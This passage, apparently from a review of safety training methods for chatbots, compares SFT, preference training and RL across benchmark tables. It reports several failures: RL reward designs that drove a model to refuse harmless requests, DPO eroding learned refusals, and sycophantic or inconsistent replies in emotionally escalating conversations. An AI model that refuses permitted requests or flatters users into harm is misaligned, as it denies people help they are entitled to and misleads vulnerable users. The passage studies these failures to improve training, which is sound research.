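| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Preference training | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

RL came first in every column, but its lead over SFT on STAR-1 was much smaller than the differences between the SFT datasets. SFT on SafeChain made Qwen3 less safe. The source of the reasoning also seems to matter. DeepSeek-R1 generated STAR-1, and SFT on it raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but raised the score of IBM's Granite model by only 0.02. Granite also had less room to improve because it started from a higher score.

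Jia, Baracaldo and Liu did not test for unnecessary refusals, and AIR-Bench scores a model by how often it refuses. A model that refused everything would get full marks, so the table can't show whether RL improved the model's judgement or only made it more cautious.

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model light SFT, then continued training it with DPO, RL or more SFT, using the same prompts and similar amounts of compute. They measured how well each version resisted hostile prompts and answered harmless ones. RL with written reasoning gave the best combination of the two. RL without reasoning also beat SFT with reasoning overall, though SFT was safer against one kind of hostile prompt.

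The researchers also varied the share of harmful prompts in the training data from 10% to 90%. This changed the balance between safety and refusals after RL, but made little difference to safety after SFT or DPO. They report that SFT overfitted to the kinds of prompt in its training data. These results are the best evidence here that models learn safety better from rewards than from demonstrations, but they come from one small model, and larger ones may generalise better from examples.

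### When rewards make a model less safe

Safety training with RL can also fail. In early runs, Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts and rewarded any reply that a moderation system rated as harmless. The reward soon stopped rising, the replies became very short, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too.

Suppose a refusal earns 1 point on a harmful prompt and 0.1 on a harmless one, where a good answer earns 0.8. If every prompt is harmful, a model that always refuses gets the highest possible average, 1. If half are harmless, it averages 0.55, while a model that tells them apart averages 0.9. Kim and colleagues similarly added harmless prompts, including some that merely sounded dangerous, and scored the responses to them for helpfulness.

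Preference training can also weaken refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO to a model that had learned to refuse through SFT, using people's preferences between ordinary chat replies. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 9.1 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for a copy that had seen safety-related text at the end of pretraining. DPO weakened the safer behaviour SFT had taught because the preferences were not about safety.

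Rare events are a problem for RL as well, because the judge evaluates only the replies the model writes in training. Developers have to look for messages that are more likely to elicit bad replies, as Kim and colleagues did by collecting prompts that their starting model handled poorly.

### Changing the user in the examples

The most striking evidence for imitation comes from an experiment that kept the SFT objective but changed the users in the training conversations. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) started from the finding that training on warm replies can make a chatbot sycophantic, and asked whether such training also makes the chatbot less safe. They had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,000 user messages from ShareGPT so that the users made the same requests but sounded sceptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure, a trait psychologists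 call low agreeableness.

In one version, the chatbot's original replies stayed as they were. In another, GPT-4o also made the replies warm and calming. The table shows the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each model failed to refuse:

| Fine-tuning | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 95.7 | 40.3 | 60.7 |
| Ordinary users, warm replies | 51.7 | 56.3 | 49.0 | 36.0 |
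| Disagreeable users, original replies | 18.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 | 32.3 |
| Disagreeable users, warm and calming replies | 42.3 | 27.7 | 41.3 | 26.7 |

After fine-tuning on the original replies paired with disagreeable user messages, all four models refused more harmful requests than before, although Cheung and Yang had added no safety labels. Changing the message can therefore change what a model learns from the same reply. Cheung and Yang suggest that friendly replies in ordinary data usually do what the user wants. When the user is disagreeable, the chatbot stays helpful without trying to please, so friendliness and compliance no longer go together.

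The experiment lacks a control that would isolate the effect of the users. No model learned from the original messages with the original replies, so some of the improvement may come from fine-tuning on these conversations. This is especially likely for Llama, which started with almost no refusals and improved after every kind of fine-tuning. The scoring was also crude, since a program counted any reply without one of about 30 refusal phrases as a failure.

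Changing only the users' messages added little or no warmth. Rewriting the replies as well made all four models warmer, but left SmolLM3 and Qwen slightly less likely to refuse than before fine-tuning. GPT-4o was also instructed to refuse harmful requests when necessary in those replies, so that version included some safety guidance. Compared with training on warm replies alone, only Llama's improvement in the table was statistically significant after correcting for testing four models.

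### Long conversations

The 2% risk in a 20-turn conversation is based on the assumption that each reply is either harmful or harmless by itself. Suppose a lonely user complains about their family every evening, and the chatbot gives replies like "That sounds exhausting" and "You deserve people who understand you." Both replies are kind, and a rater who saw either one alone would probably mark it as safe. But after three weeks of such replies, the user may have stopped answering their sister's calls.

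Cheung and Yang note that several lawsuits in late 2025 accused OpenAI of letting ChatGPT's sycophantic replies encourage suicidal thoughts. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots behave as a user's emotions rise. A simulated user described a morally difficult situation over six turns, either at an even pace or with growing anger followed by withdrawal. Another language model then checked the conversations for breakdowns, such as repeating the same refusal or agreeing that a harmful act hardly mattered.

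Escalation raised the share of conversations with a breakdown from 64.4% to 76.9% for GPT-4o and from 78.9% to 90.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one exchange, a chatbot told the user that what they had done was not a big deal, then two turns later demanded that they take full responsibility. Many of these breakdowns were more awkward than dangerous. Even without escalation, the judge found a breakdown in 84.3% of conversations on harmless subjects. The models are also old, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the comparison shows that a test with calm users can miss failures.

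The study also tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned further on emotional support. It scored higher than the original on empathy (6.81 vs. 6.47 out of 10) but lower on ethical guidance (6.38 vs. 6.58). Learning to imitate supportive replies apparently made the model better at comforting users but slightly worse at challenging them.

SFT could teach a chatbot when to change its approach if the demonstrations were long conversations in which a skilled person did so. For the lonely user, the demonstrations would need to include someone asking, after several sympathetic replies, when the user last spoke to their sister. RL could reward the same behaviour, but only with a judge that assesses the whole conversation and considers more than the user's mood, since the question might briefly make the user feel worse. Cheung and Yang tested their method on 50 conversations of several turns.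 The warm model failed in three and their model failed in one. These are too few failures to tell whether including difficult users in the training data makes long conversations safer.
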